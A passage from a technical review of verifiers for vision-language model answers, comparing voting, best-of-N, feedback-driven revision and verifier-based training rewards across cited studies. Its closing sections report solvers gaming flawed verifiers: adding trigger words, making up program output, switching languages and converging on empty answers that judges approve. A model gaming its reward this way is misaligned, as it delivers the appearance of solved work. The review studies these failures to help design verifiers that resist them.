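Voting also takes much less compute than checking every answer. In the earlier example, an attempt takes 1 unit, a check takes 6 and a direct answer from the larger model takes 10, so using the verifier to choose the best of eight answers would take 8 + 48 = 56 units. The same compute would allow a vote over 56 answers from the solver or five from the larger model. Comparisons that use the same number of answers for voting and verification leave out the compute used for the checks.

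Extra votes soon stop helping, however. *Diversity Matters* (2026) tested seven VLMs on six benchmarks and found that voting among one model's answers brought only modest gains, because the answers were too similar. Voting also adds no new visual evidence. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) points out that the solver uses the image when it writes each answer, but the step that counts the answers doesn't use it again.

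*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), a text-only study, found that score-only verifiers are more practical on realistic compute budgets than verifiers that write out their checks.

### Tests on image questions

Ahmadpour and colleagues compared these methods on several VLMs, using Gemini 2.0 Flash as the verifier for MMMU. The table gives accuracy for a single answer with written reasoning, best-of-N with the verifier, and majority vote.

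| Solver | One answer (%) | Best-of-N with Gemini (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.1 | 47.1 | 45.2 |
| Mulberry-8B | 39.0 | 37.1 | 40.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 45.2 | 43.3 | 42.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.7 | 43.8 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 67.6 | 62.5 |

The results only weakly support the abstract's claim that external verification is the most reliable method for open models. For two of the three open solvers on MMMU, selection by Gemini was less accurate than a single answer. On MathVista, where the open solvers had no closed model as a verifier, voting beat best-of-N for all three by 4 to 7 points. Across both benchmarks, voting was ahead in four of the six comparisons for open models. For the closed models, best-of-N beat voting in all four comparisons.

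Most of the published percentages fit a sample of about 210 questions per benchmark. If that is the sample size, Qwen gets four more MMMU questions right using Gemini than using a vote.

Having Gemini answer questions directly worked far better than having it check the smaller models' answers. Gemini scored 61.4% with one answer per question, over 14 points more than the best open solver scored with Gemini as its verifier. When answering directly, it would also have needed to process each question only once, instead of checking every candidate answer.

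Gains were small on MMBench, which mostly tests perception. Of the 162 questions across all categories, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 132 right when answering directly, 129 with best-of-N and 140 with voting. Gemini got 128 right when answering directly and 138 when it wrote out its reasoning, but best-of-N with a verifier gave 137 and voting 139. Ahmadpour and colleagues suggest that if the model has misperceived the image, several lines of reasoning based on that mistake won't correct it.

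*Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (Baxevanakis and Yang, 2026) reports a larger test, which also found no clear advantage over voting. Two small VLMs each answered 4,651 school exam questions in 11 languages, with eight attempts per question. If at least five attempts agreed, the system kept that answer. Otherwise, a verifier chose the answer. The verifier was either a critic that needed no special training or Qwen-VL-PRM-7B, the step verifier that Ong and colleagues trained.

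| Solver | Majority vote (%) | Critic (%) | Qwen-VL-PRM-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.60 | 65.60 | 66.05 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.49 | 81.01 | 81.40 |

The one improvement, 0.45 points, could easily be due to chance. With Qwen3.5-4B as the solver, the trained verifier corrected 51 of the vote's wrong answers but replaced 55 of its right answers with wrong ones. The critic's scores barely differed between right answers, which averaged 0.713, and wrong ones, which averaged 0.687. The critic also required three more model calls per checked answer, and the trained verifier required one.

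Baxevanakis and Yang also used the trained verifier to guide the solver's reasoning step by step. This was 0.39 points less accurate than voting and used 8.7 times as much compute. Doubling the number of attempts from 8 to 16 raised accuracy by 0.15 points, while doubling the length limit on each attempt raised it by 3.7, because many attempts had reached the limit before giving an answer. Replacing Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the newer Qwen3.5-4B raised accuracy by 11.4 points.

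The verifier, Qwen-VL-PRM-7B, was larger than the solver, Qwen3.5-4B, but came from an older generation, so the test is weak evidence of how a much stronger verifier from another family would perform. Voting sometimes failed too. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it lowered accuracy on Chinese questions by 2.8 points, apparently because the attempts often shared the same mistake.

Training a solver to score its own answers can reduce the compute needed for best-of-N. In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to write an answer and then a score from 0 to 1. When they rewarded scores that matched the answer's correctness, nearly all scores rose to 1 within 17 training steps, which made them useless for ranking. Rewarding the model for scoring its correct answers above its wrong ones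 avoided this. The full method improved accuracy by 2.8 points on MathVista and 1.4 on MMMU. Because the same model solves and verifies, it may still misread the same bar in a chart both times.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All these accuracy figures count an answer as correct if it matches the answer key, even if the reasoning is wrong. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a manual check of the reasoning behind text-only maths answers that a verifier had selected from up to 256 attempts. The checkers looked for missing steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, but ignored small slips that didn't affect the answer.

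Drawing more attempts raised accuracy, but some right answers still had flawed reasoning. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning was higher on harder problems. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B listed seven steps, such as deriving and simplifying a formula, without doing any of the calculations, then gave a final answer that matched the key.

Models can also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning when the task involves images. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 150 visual puzzles, and it solved 41%. Of its correct answers, 29.0% contained perception errors, and only 54.8% were free of errors. In *World Models in Words* (2026), a test of physical reasoning about images, the share of correct answers with physically impossible reasoning ranged from 18% to 42% across seven models. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate model, had the lowest share.

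Suppose that 29% of the correct answers in the example of 100 chart questions rest on a misread image, and that the verifier judges only the final answer. Of the 66 answers it accepts, 54 are correct, but only about 38 of those are based on an accurate reading. The difference may not matter to someone who needs only the number, but it does if people will rely on the explanation or if the solutions will become training data.

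A verifier that judges the reasoning should reject the other 16, so a team that requires both the answer and the reasoning to be right will probably need more attempts. A majority vote on final answers counts a correct answer the same whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound.

### When the verifier rejects every answer

A system that limits the number of attempts needs a rule for when the verifier accepts none of them. In the table of 1,000 questions, the verifier rejects all three attempts on 72, about 70 of them from the harder half. Keeping the last attempt, as Lu and colleagues did, would give the right answer to only about 5 of the 72.

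The larger model could answer those questions directly. At 10 units each, this would raise the average per question by only 0.7 units. If its answers aren't reliable enough either, the system can abstain or ask a person, who should see the rejected answers and the verifier's objections. For a chart, the person may then only need to read one disputed bar.

The person still won't see the 206 wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Allowing two attempts instead of three would reduce that number to 177, but the person would have 76 more questions to review, including 47 that the system would otherwise have answered correctly. The right number of attempts depends on how many questions the team can review and how much harm a wrong answer does.

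A labeled trial sets the limit better than a fixed rule. Iyengar's planning method used these trials to choose settings such as the number of attempts, the number of checks and the acceptance threshold. In tests on text and code, versions of it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one test condition.

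## Using feedback to revise an answer

After the verifier rejects an answer, the solver can resample, starting again without seeing the old answer, or revise the old answer using the verifier's feedback. If the solver misread a bar in a chart, feedback that identifies the bar should give it a better chance of answering correctly than resampling. But if the verifier rejects a correct answer, its feedback can lead the solver to change it.

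### Accuracy after one revision

The result of a revision depends on two new quantities as well as the verifier's error rates. One is w, the chance that the solver repairs a wrong answer after the verifier rejects it. The other is c, the chance that a correct answer stays correct after the verifier wrongly rejects it. Suppose that w is 0.3 and c is 0.5 for the earlier 100 chart questions, and that the solver leaves accepted answers alone:

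| First answer | Verdict | Number | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accept | 54 | 54 |
| Correct | Reject | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong | Accept | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong | Reject | 28 | 8.4 |
| Total | | 100 | 65.4 |

In general, with p as the solver's accuracy before revision:

accuracy after revision = p(1 − g) + pgc + (1 − p)(1 − f)w

Here accuracy rises from 60% to 65.4%. If f is 0.71, the rate that Jin and colleagues measured on medical images, the solver can try to repair only 11.6 of the 40 wrong answers, and accuracy reaches 60.5%.

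A stricter verifier can leave the solver less accurate than it would be with no verifier. Suppose the solver starts with 60 correct answers out of 100, and the verifier rejects 90% of the wrong answers but also 30% of the correct ones. If revision fixes 30% of the rejected wrong answers and only 30% of the rejected correct ones stay correct, the solver gains 10.8 correct answers and loses 12.6, so accuracy falls from 60% to 58.2%.

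Revision raises accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it spoils:

(1 − p)(1 − f)w > pg(1 − c)

w has to exceed 0.11 with the first verifier and 0.35 with the strict one. This threshold also rises with the solver's accuracy, because a better solver has more correct answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. If the solver gets 90 of 100 answers right, the first verifier rejects 9 correct answers and 7 wrong ones. The solver then spoils 4.5 of the correct answers and repairs 2.1 of the wrong ones, so accuracy drops to 87.6%.

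A revised answer can beat the original even if the feedback didn't help, because a fresh attempt without feedback would also fix some mistakes. In the previous section's example, the solver was right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% on the other half. If it answers every rejected question again without feedback, w is 0.375, c is 0.75, and accuracy reaches 69.0%. Feedback that gives a w of 0.3 and a c of 0.5 is therefore worse than a fresh attempt. This can happen if the solver sees its old reasoning and repeats it.

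### How often solvers repair their mistakes

Even very good feedback leaves some mistakes uncorrected. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on text-only questions with five solvers, including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback, and the solver could try up to ten times. Only wrong answers were revised, so accuracy could not fall.

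All the solvers stopped improving before they reached the accuracy they would have had if they had used all the feedback. Most of the gains came in the first two to four rounds. Even the best solvers ended 15 to 25% short of that target on problems from AIME, a maths competition, and 3 to 8% short on GPQA science questions. The researchers sorted the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking never solved, and attributed most of the failures to the model not using sound feedback and a smaller share to poor feedback.

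The content of the feedback still mattered. After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick had solved 73.3% of the 30 AIME problems, 26.7 percentage points (eight problems) more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. A verifier without an answer key will write worse feedback than GPT-4.1 mini did with one, so these results are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for a chart checker. The solvers are also more than a year old, and newer models may use feedback better.

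Repair rates can be much lower when the feedback is produced without an answer key. In *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026), Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B revised text-only answers that a check had flagged. Huang puts the success rate at 5 to 16%, but the published figures for ten combinations of model and checking method range from 10.9% to 44.4%. The two highest, 22.2% and 44.4%, are based on only nine revisions each. Across all 587 revisions, the success rate is about 14%.

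This figure only approximates w, because the denominator is every answer the check flagged, including any that were already correct. The already correct answers were probably more likely to end up correct than the others, so the repair rate for wrong answers alone is probably below 14%. With a w of 0.14, revision would raise accuracy in the chart example only from 60% to 60.9%. But Huang's problems were hard for these models, and a small solver could repair more answers on easier chart questions.

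### Human and model critiques of visual reasoning

*VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares good and poor feedback on 1,645 answers that seven VLMs gave to image questions. People marked each reasoning step as right or wrong and explained the errors. Other VLMs then corrected the answers using either these human critiques or their own.

The study scores each model by its correction gain, which is the share of wrong answers it corrected minus the share of correct answers it made wrong. The table gives this gain in percentage points for six of the models.

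| Model making the corrections | With human critiques | With its own critiques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| InternVL2-76B | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 52.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 31.5 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.8 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 2.3 | −17.9 |

Nine of the 23 models that made corrections had a negative gain when using their own critiques, but none did when using human critiques. InternVL2-8B could use good feedback but couldn't write it. A larger verifier should help most in cases like this, though how much it helps depends on how close its critiques come to a person's. On the study's measure of critique quality, GPT-4o scored 52.4 and people scored 86.5. Today's best models would presumably score higher than GPT-4o did in 2024.

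A positive correction gain doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because it gives equal weight to the share of wrong answers fixed and the share of correct answers spoiled, even when most answers are correct to begin with. In this collection, 69% of the answers were correct before revision, so InternVL2-8B's gain of 5.4 points would mean lower accuracy if it had spoiled more than about 4% of the correct answers.

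Wu and colleagues also found that models were worse at criticizing claims about the image than at criticizing verbal reasoning, and that they tended to accept what they read. When they did find an error, they often treated later steps as wrong because of it. On a chart, such a verifier could correctly flag one misread bar and then tell the solver to redo a correct reading of another. Their remedy, LookBack, lists the claims that depend on the image and checks each one against it before writing the critique. These critiques improved correction by up to 11.5%.

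### Revising or starting again

A solver that revises its answer may keep the faulty reasoning. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (Li, Wu and Boulet, 2026) therefore has the solver write a new answer without access to its old one. Instead of feedback on the old answer, the solver gets examples of similar mistakes that a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, has corrected.

The experiments covered nine sets of text-only questions and used the answer key to decide which answers needed another attempt. The table compares the method with two alternatives. In Reflexion, the solver reflects on its failure and tries again, for up to three rounds. The other alternative takes three independent attempts and chooses a correct answer if there is one.

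| Solver | Three independent attempts (%) | Three rounds of Reflexion (%) | One new answer with examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1 | 73.3 | 75.9 |

Reflexion's lead over independent attempts is less impressive than it looks. On the three maths sets, GPT-3.5 scored between 1.8 points lower and 1.0 point higher with Reflexion than with independent attempts. One of its larger gains, 11.3 points, came on yes-or-no questions about coin flips, where learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one.

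The new answers did better, but part of that gain must come from the stronger model's examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the old answer. It also used perfect verdicts, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the method would turn into wrong ones with a real verifier. For charts, a team could try giving the solver only the verifier's instruction to reread the 2020 bar, without the old trace.

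### Five rounds of revision on medical images

Jin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that using feedback to revise answers can reduce accuracy on image questions. They had six small VLMs check and revise their own answers in a five-round loop, starting from 6,000 medical answers. After each check, the solver received its previous answer, the verdict and the verifier's explanation. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

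Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong when accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Those corrections alone would have raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 points. Since accuracy fell by 2.6 points overall, the loop must have made roughly 8% to 15% of the initially correct answers wrong.

The prompt may have caused some of this damage. It included the verifier's verdict, but the instruction was to "provide a corrected answer" even when the verifier had judged the answer correct. The solver could therefore have changed answers that the verifier had accepted. Leaving accepted answers unchanged, as the revision formula assumes, should do less harm.

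Each round also gives the verifier another chance to accept a mistake. Over the five rounds, 87.7% of the initially wrong answers led to at least one false acceptance. Replacing the ordinary check with MirageCheck cut that share to 42.7% and prevented a loss in accuracy. But final accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start, perhaps because the same small models still had to correct the answers.

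A larger verifier from another family could also supply readings that these solvers lack.

### Feedback on each step

In *Guided Verifier*, the verifier responds while the solver is still working, so that a misreading doesn't affect the rest of the solution. The solver writes one small step and ends with a question for the verifier. The verifier scores the step as 1 or 0 and writes guidance for the next one. The solver isn't supposed to give its final answer until the verifier confirms the solution.

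Sun and colleagues give an example of a question about the sum of two bars in a chart. The solver first described the task without giving any values, and the verifier told it to read both bars. The solver read them as 3 and 9. The verifier confirmed the readings and told the solver to add them, and the solver correctly answered 12.

The solver receives its own earlier steps but only the verifier's latest guidance. The verifier receives the image, the question and all the steps but none of its own earlier guidance, so that it won't approve a step merely because the solver followed its advice. Versions that kept earlier verifier responses in the context used more tokens, and their accuracy peaked at 0.70 or 0.71 during training, compared with 0.75 with this setup.

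The verifier learned this role from CoRe, a dataset of simulated dialogues about maths problems with images. GPT-4o judged each solver step ten times. Sun and colleagues labelled a step valid if the average judgment was at least 0.7 and invalid if it was at most 0.3, and discarded the labels in between.

Only about 5% of the labelled steps are invalid, or about one for every two dialogues. Sun and colleagues also removed any dialogue with more than 15% invalid steps, so a ten-step dialogue can contain at most one invalid step. The verifier therefore gets few examples of a solver repeating the same mistake, the case *Feedback Friction* found to be the hardest.

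### The claim about errors per step

Sun and colleagues also argue theoretically for checking each step. Let e be the solver's error rate per step, d the share of errors that the verifier misses, and T the number of steps. The chance that every step is valid is (1 − e)^T without a verifier and, by their estimate, (1 − ed)^T with one. If e is 0.05, d is 0.3 and T is 10, the verifier raises the chance from 60% to 86%.

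This assumes that the solver repairs every error the verifier catches and that the verifier never rejects a valid step. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues allow for false rejections and show that the verifier helps only if e(1 − d) exceeds (1 − e)a, where a is the share of valid steps it rejects. This is the earlier break-even condition applied to a single step, with w = 1 and c = 0. In the example, a must be below 3.7%.

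Using the repair and survival rates from the chart example gives a very different picture:

| Assumptions | Valid steps (%) | All ten steps valid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 95.0 | 60 |
| Solver repairs all caught errors, no false rejections | 98.5 | 86 |
| Solver repairs 30% of caught errors, no false rejections | 96.1 | 67 |
| Solver repairs 30%, verifier rejects 10% of valid steps and half of those survive | 91.3 | 40 |

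False rejections do so much damage here because 95% of the steps are already valid. A verifier that comments on every step should object only when it is very confident, even if that means missing some errors.

### Gains without training the solver

The measured gains from step-by-step feedback are much smaller than the theorem suggests. The table shows the accuracy of two untrained solvers working alone, with an untrained verifier, and with a verifier trained on CoRe. Each verifier is the same size as its solver. The geometry and algebra questions come from MathVista.

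| Solver | Test | Alone (%) | Untrained verifier (%) | Trained verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | MathVerse | 43.76 | 46.14 | 46.98 |
| 4 billion | Geometry | 62.98 | 64.42 | 67.79 |
| 4 billion | Algebra | 61.21 | 62.99 | 69.40 |
| 4 billion | MMMU | 60.22 | 57.89 | 62.78 |
| 8 billion | MathVerse | 46.83 | 45.69 | 47.23 |
| 8 billion | Geometry | 67.31 | 63.46 | 70.67 |
| 8 billion | Algebra | 64.06 | 69.75 | 69.40 |
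| 8 billion | MMMU | 62.44 | 63.00 | 64.22 |

The smaller solver gained more from the trained verifier than the larger one on all four tests. On MathVerse, it gained 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for the larger solver. With the trained verifier, the 4-billion-parameter solver scored slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter model working alone, though the dialogue uses more tokens than a single answer.

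This pattern fits the break-even condition because a weaker solver makes more mistakes that feedback can fix and has fewer correct answers to lose. But smaller models aren't necessarily better at following feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, the two newer and stronger Llama models gained at least as much from detailed feedback as the older one did. In *VISCO*, the larger InternVL2 model made better use of human critiques than the smaller one, but the reverse was true for Qwen2-VL.

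Two dialogues show how false acceptances and false rejections by the verifier can affect the result. In one, the solver had to count the baseballs in four buckets and wrote that each held 6. The verifier confirmed this, and the solver answered 24 instead of 20. The transcript shows that the verifier accepted the solver's own mistake, although Sun and colleagues describe the verifier as misguiding the solver. In the other, the solver correctly found an angle of 40° and the verifier rejected it. The solver kept its answer, so the false rejection only added an extra round.

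Bad guidance can also introduce a mistake. In a geometry problem, an untrained verifier suggested halving a 110° angle, based on a rule that didn't apply. The solver accepted the suggestion and answered 55° instead of the correct 35°.

### How many rounds to allow

The first round should bring the largest gain, because later rounds involve questions the solver has already failed to fix. In the chart example, suppose the verifier checks every revised answer and sends back any it rejects again. The table compares a repair rate that stays at 0.3 with one that halves after each round. The verifier's error rates and c stay the same.

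| Rounds of revision | Accuracy if w stays at 0.3 (%) | Accuracy if w halves each round (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| 2 | 69.6 | 67.2 |
| 3 | 71.8 | 67.8 |

The second column is more realistic, given how quickly gains slowed in *Feedback Friction*. Two rounds are a reasonable limit for a verifier without an answer key, and four are probably enough even when the feedback is excellent. Extra rounds of self-critique can add very little accuracy. In Huang's text-only comparison, a model that criticized and revised its own work for three rounds reached 27.2% accuracy, while a single answer reached 26.9% with about a quarter of the tokens.

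The loop should stop as soon as the verifier accepts an answer, since the medical study shows that asking for a correction after that point is risky. The program running the loop should also catch contradictory messages from the verifier. In *Guided Verifier*, one version of the solver served as the verifier during its training. It rejected a flawed argument but ended the dialogue in the same message, which let the wrong answer through.

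### When to keep the first answer

If the verifier also rejects the revision, the system can return the first answer. This recovers correct answers that the solver changed to wrong ones, but it also discards some revisions that corrected a wrong answer. The table shows the effect in the chart example, assuming that the verifier's errors on the two answers are independent.

| f | g | c | Always return the revision (%) | Return it only if accepted (%) |
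|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 60.5 | 61.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 58.2 | 66.3 |

The strict verifier benefits most because it rarely accepts the wrong answers that its own false rejections produce. But this result depends on its errors on the original and revised answers being independent, which is a strong assumption. Suppose the verifier misreads the museum's 2020 bar as 45 and rejects the correct answer, 1.5. If the solver follows the feedback and answers 1.33, the verifier will probably accept the new answer because it matches the misreading. If this happened every time a false rejection led to a wrong answer, the strict verifier's 66.3% would fall to 55.0%.

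When the original and revised answers depend on different readings of a bar in a chart, a model from another family should read that bar without seeing either answer. If its reading doesn't support the revision, the system should keep the original answer.

### Deciding whether to revise at all

A team can also estimate c and w from the labelled test set described in the section on measuring errors. With 320 wrong answers and a false acceptance rate of 30%, the verifier rejects about 224, enough to estimate a repair rate of 0.3 to within 6 percentage points. With 320 correct answers and a false rejection rate of 10%, it rejects only about 32, so the margin for c is about 17 points. A team close to break-even needs more correct answers in its test set.

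The same rejected questions should also go back to the solver for a fresh attempt without feedback. If the fresh attempts do as well as the revisions, the feedback adds nothing and the verifier only needs to return a verdict. If the revisions do better on misread charts but worse on other errors, the system can send feedback only when it identifies a specific bar or label to reread.

If a solver repeats its answer after feedback that identifies the error, repeating the feedback probably won't help. Jiang and colleagues found that solvers answering multiple-choice questions often kept choosing the same one or two options, even after being told those options were wrong. Forbidding earlier answers and sampling more randomly helped, but the solvers still fell short of the target. Different models kept failing on different questions, so the next attempt should go to another model, which can be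 the larger one already serving as the verifier.

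## Using verdicts as a training reward

A system that uses a verifier to select or revise answers must run it on every question. When verdicts serve as a training reward, the verifier runs only during training, and the trained solver can answer without it. This makes it more practical to use a verifier that needs a lot of compute, but the solver retains what it learned from the verifier's mistakes.

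Most of the evidence comes from text-only maths and code. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, and 44 of the 46 that trained a solver used a Qwen model. They conclude that the outcome of training depends less on how often the verifier is wrong than on whether the solver can learn to trigger its mistakes.

### How verdicts change the solver

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in four steps. The solver writes several answers to the same question, and the verifier gives each one a reward. A formula then compares each reward with the group's average, and training adjusts the solver's weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

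Suppose the solver answers the museum question eight times, and the verifier accepts five answers (reward 1) and rejects three (reward 0). The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each accepted answer an "advantage" of +0.77 and each rejected one −1.29. If two of the accepted answers are wrong, giving 2 instead of 1.5, training reinforces them as strongly as the three correct ones.

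If the verifier accepts or rejects all eight answers, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the question. It also can't learn a correct solution that it never produces, because the verifier has nothing to reward.

### Why errors weaken the reward

With a perfect verifier, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a difference of 1. With a false rejection rate of g and a false acceptance rate of f, correct answers earn 1 − g on average and wrong answers earn f, so the difference is:

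J = (1 − g) − f = 1 − f − g

The table applies this to the earlier example of a solver that is right 60% of the time. The last column shows the difference divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

| Verifier | Average reward for correct answers | Average reward for wrong answers | J | Difference in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| f = 0.30, g = 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
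| f = 0.71, g = 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

The verifier with f at 0.71 also wastes more questions. It accepts 82% of all answers, so if every question is equally hard, it accepts all eight answers in about 21% of groups. The verifier with f at 0.30 does so in about 4%.

Rad and colleagues used J to predict how training goes when a verifier's errors are random, meaning they depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. The solver should keep improving if J is positive, drift without improving if J is zero, and get worse if J is negative. They estimate that training with J at 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. By the same rule, it would take about 1.7 times as many with J at 0.60 and about five times as many at 0.19.

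### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly flipping some of the rewards. The solver improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative. But a positive J didn't guarantee the same final score within the training budget. According to Gupta and Joshi, the solver scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

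Some solvers still learn well when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems, using unit tests as the verifier. They reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share of the groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached with correct rewards. At 30%, it was two points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, because there were only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting.

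Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average update is 1 − 2p times the correct one. When p is 0.2, the average update keeps the correct direction at 60% of the size. Flipping the results of individual programs did more harm, lowering the best score from 90.0% to 86.4% at a rate of only 10%.

Solvers also differ in how well they tolerate incorrect rewards. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, close to its 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

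A VLM's mistakes on charts are unlikely to be random. If the verifier and solver both misread the same faint bar, the solver will get the wrong reward every time it sees that chart. The closest experiment in the review replaced correct answer keys with the solver's own wrong answers to maths problems. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Testing with randomly flipped verdicts would therefore make a verifier from the solver's own family look safer than it is.

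### Errors the solver can exploit

A solver can't learn to trigger a verifier's random errors, but it can learn to trigger errors that depend on how it writes an answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted such errors in a verifier for sums of decimal numbers in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a correct verifier.

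| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or rejections | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejecting correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, with similar final accuracy |
| Accepting wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stopped rising too early |
| Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stopped rising too early |
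| Accepting any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapsed |

In one comparison, Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The two planted errors are almost identical, but the solver could start with "Certainly!" and then do the sum as before. To use "python", it learned to write code that it couldn't run and make up the output.

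Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the "conditional advantage", the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a correct verifier. Suppose a chart solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts any answer that describes the bars in great detail. If 80% of the detailed answers are right, the conditional advantage is +0.41, and rewarding detail will at first favor correct answers. If only 20% are right, it is −0.82, and the same reward will at first favor wrong ones.

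The trigger's initial frequency also matters. In the arithmetic experiments, triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at first, but tended to disappear before the solver could exploit them if they were rare. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage could spread even if they were rare at first, because they appeared in correct answers. Once nearly every answer contained the trigger, the verifier accepted nearly everything and learning stopped.

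This is why J at the start of training can be misleading. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors, accepting only errors that were too high, or only errors that were too low. This lowered the initial false acceptance rate but made the final results worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward pushed the solver's answers in one direction.

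The same could happen with charts. A solver trained only on EVPV's matching rule, with its 15% tolerance, would earn no extra reward for reading bars more precisely. If the verifier accepted slightly high readings but rejected slightly low ones, training could teach the solver to overestimate.

Solvers can also learn to avoid false rejections, sometimes in unhelpful ways. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. But if a verifier rejects every answer about one type of chart, the solver can't avoid the false rejections and gets no useful reward for those questions.

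### When judges accept empty answers

Language models used as judges can have exploitable errors that nobody planted. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges can approve trivial text that contains no solution, even when they have the correct answer for comparison.

Solvers have learned to exploit such errors during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which about 94% of the solver's outputs became the same short introduction with no solution. In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the solver converged on within about 170 steps.

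Training the judge to reject known examples helps only partly. In one experiment in the review, it cut the average number of false acceptances per run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses, but a new search still found text that the improved judges accepted in 9% to 31% of cases.

### Whether a larger verifier gives a better reward

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. Qwen3-8B was the solver in every run.

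| Source of the reward | Best score (%) | Final score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.4 | 65.2 |

Even the smaller verifier helped at first, raising the solver's score from 48.7% before training to a peak at step 39. The score then fell while the reward kept rising. Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong results than the larger one did.

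The comparison favors the larger verifier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. Each verifier was used in only one run, and the two runs produced different programs to judge. The larger model also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the gap in computation is smaller than you would expect from the models' names.

Larger judges aren't reliably better at rejecting empty answers. In tests that Gupta and Joshi summarize, Qwen2.5-72B accepted content-free text 66.8% of the time and Llama-3-70B 80.6%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends mid-sized judges.

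These findings are compatible because judging a real attempt and rejecting an empty one are different skills. A larger model may be better at following a program or reading a chart and still approve text that contains no solution. That weakness affects training only if the solver happens to produce such text and the verifier rewards it. A team choosing a larger verifier for its accuracy still needs to test it on empty and irrelevant answers.

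A stronger judge may also remain more reliable as training continues. In one of the review's studies, on medical answers, a weak judge increasingly credited answers with meeting criteria they didn't meet. These mistakes rose from 39% to 65% of the newly credited criteria. A strong judge showed no such trend.

### Grading only the consistency of the reasoning

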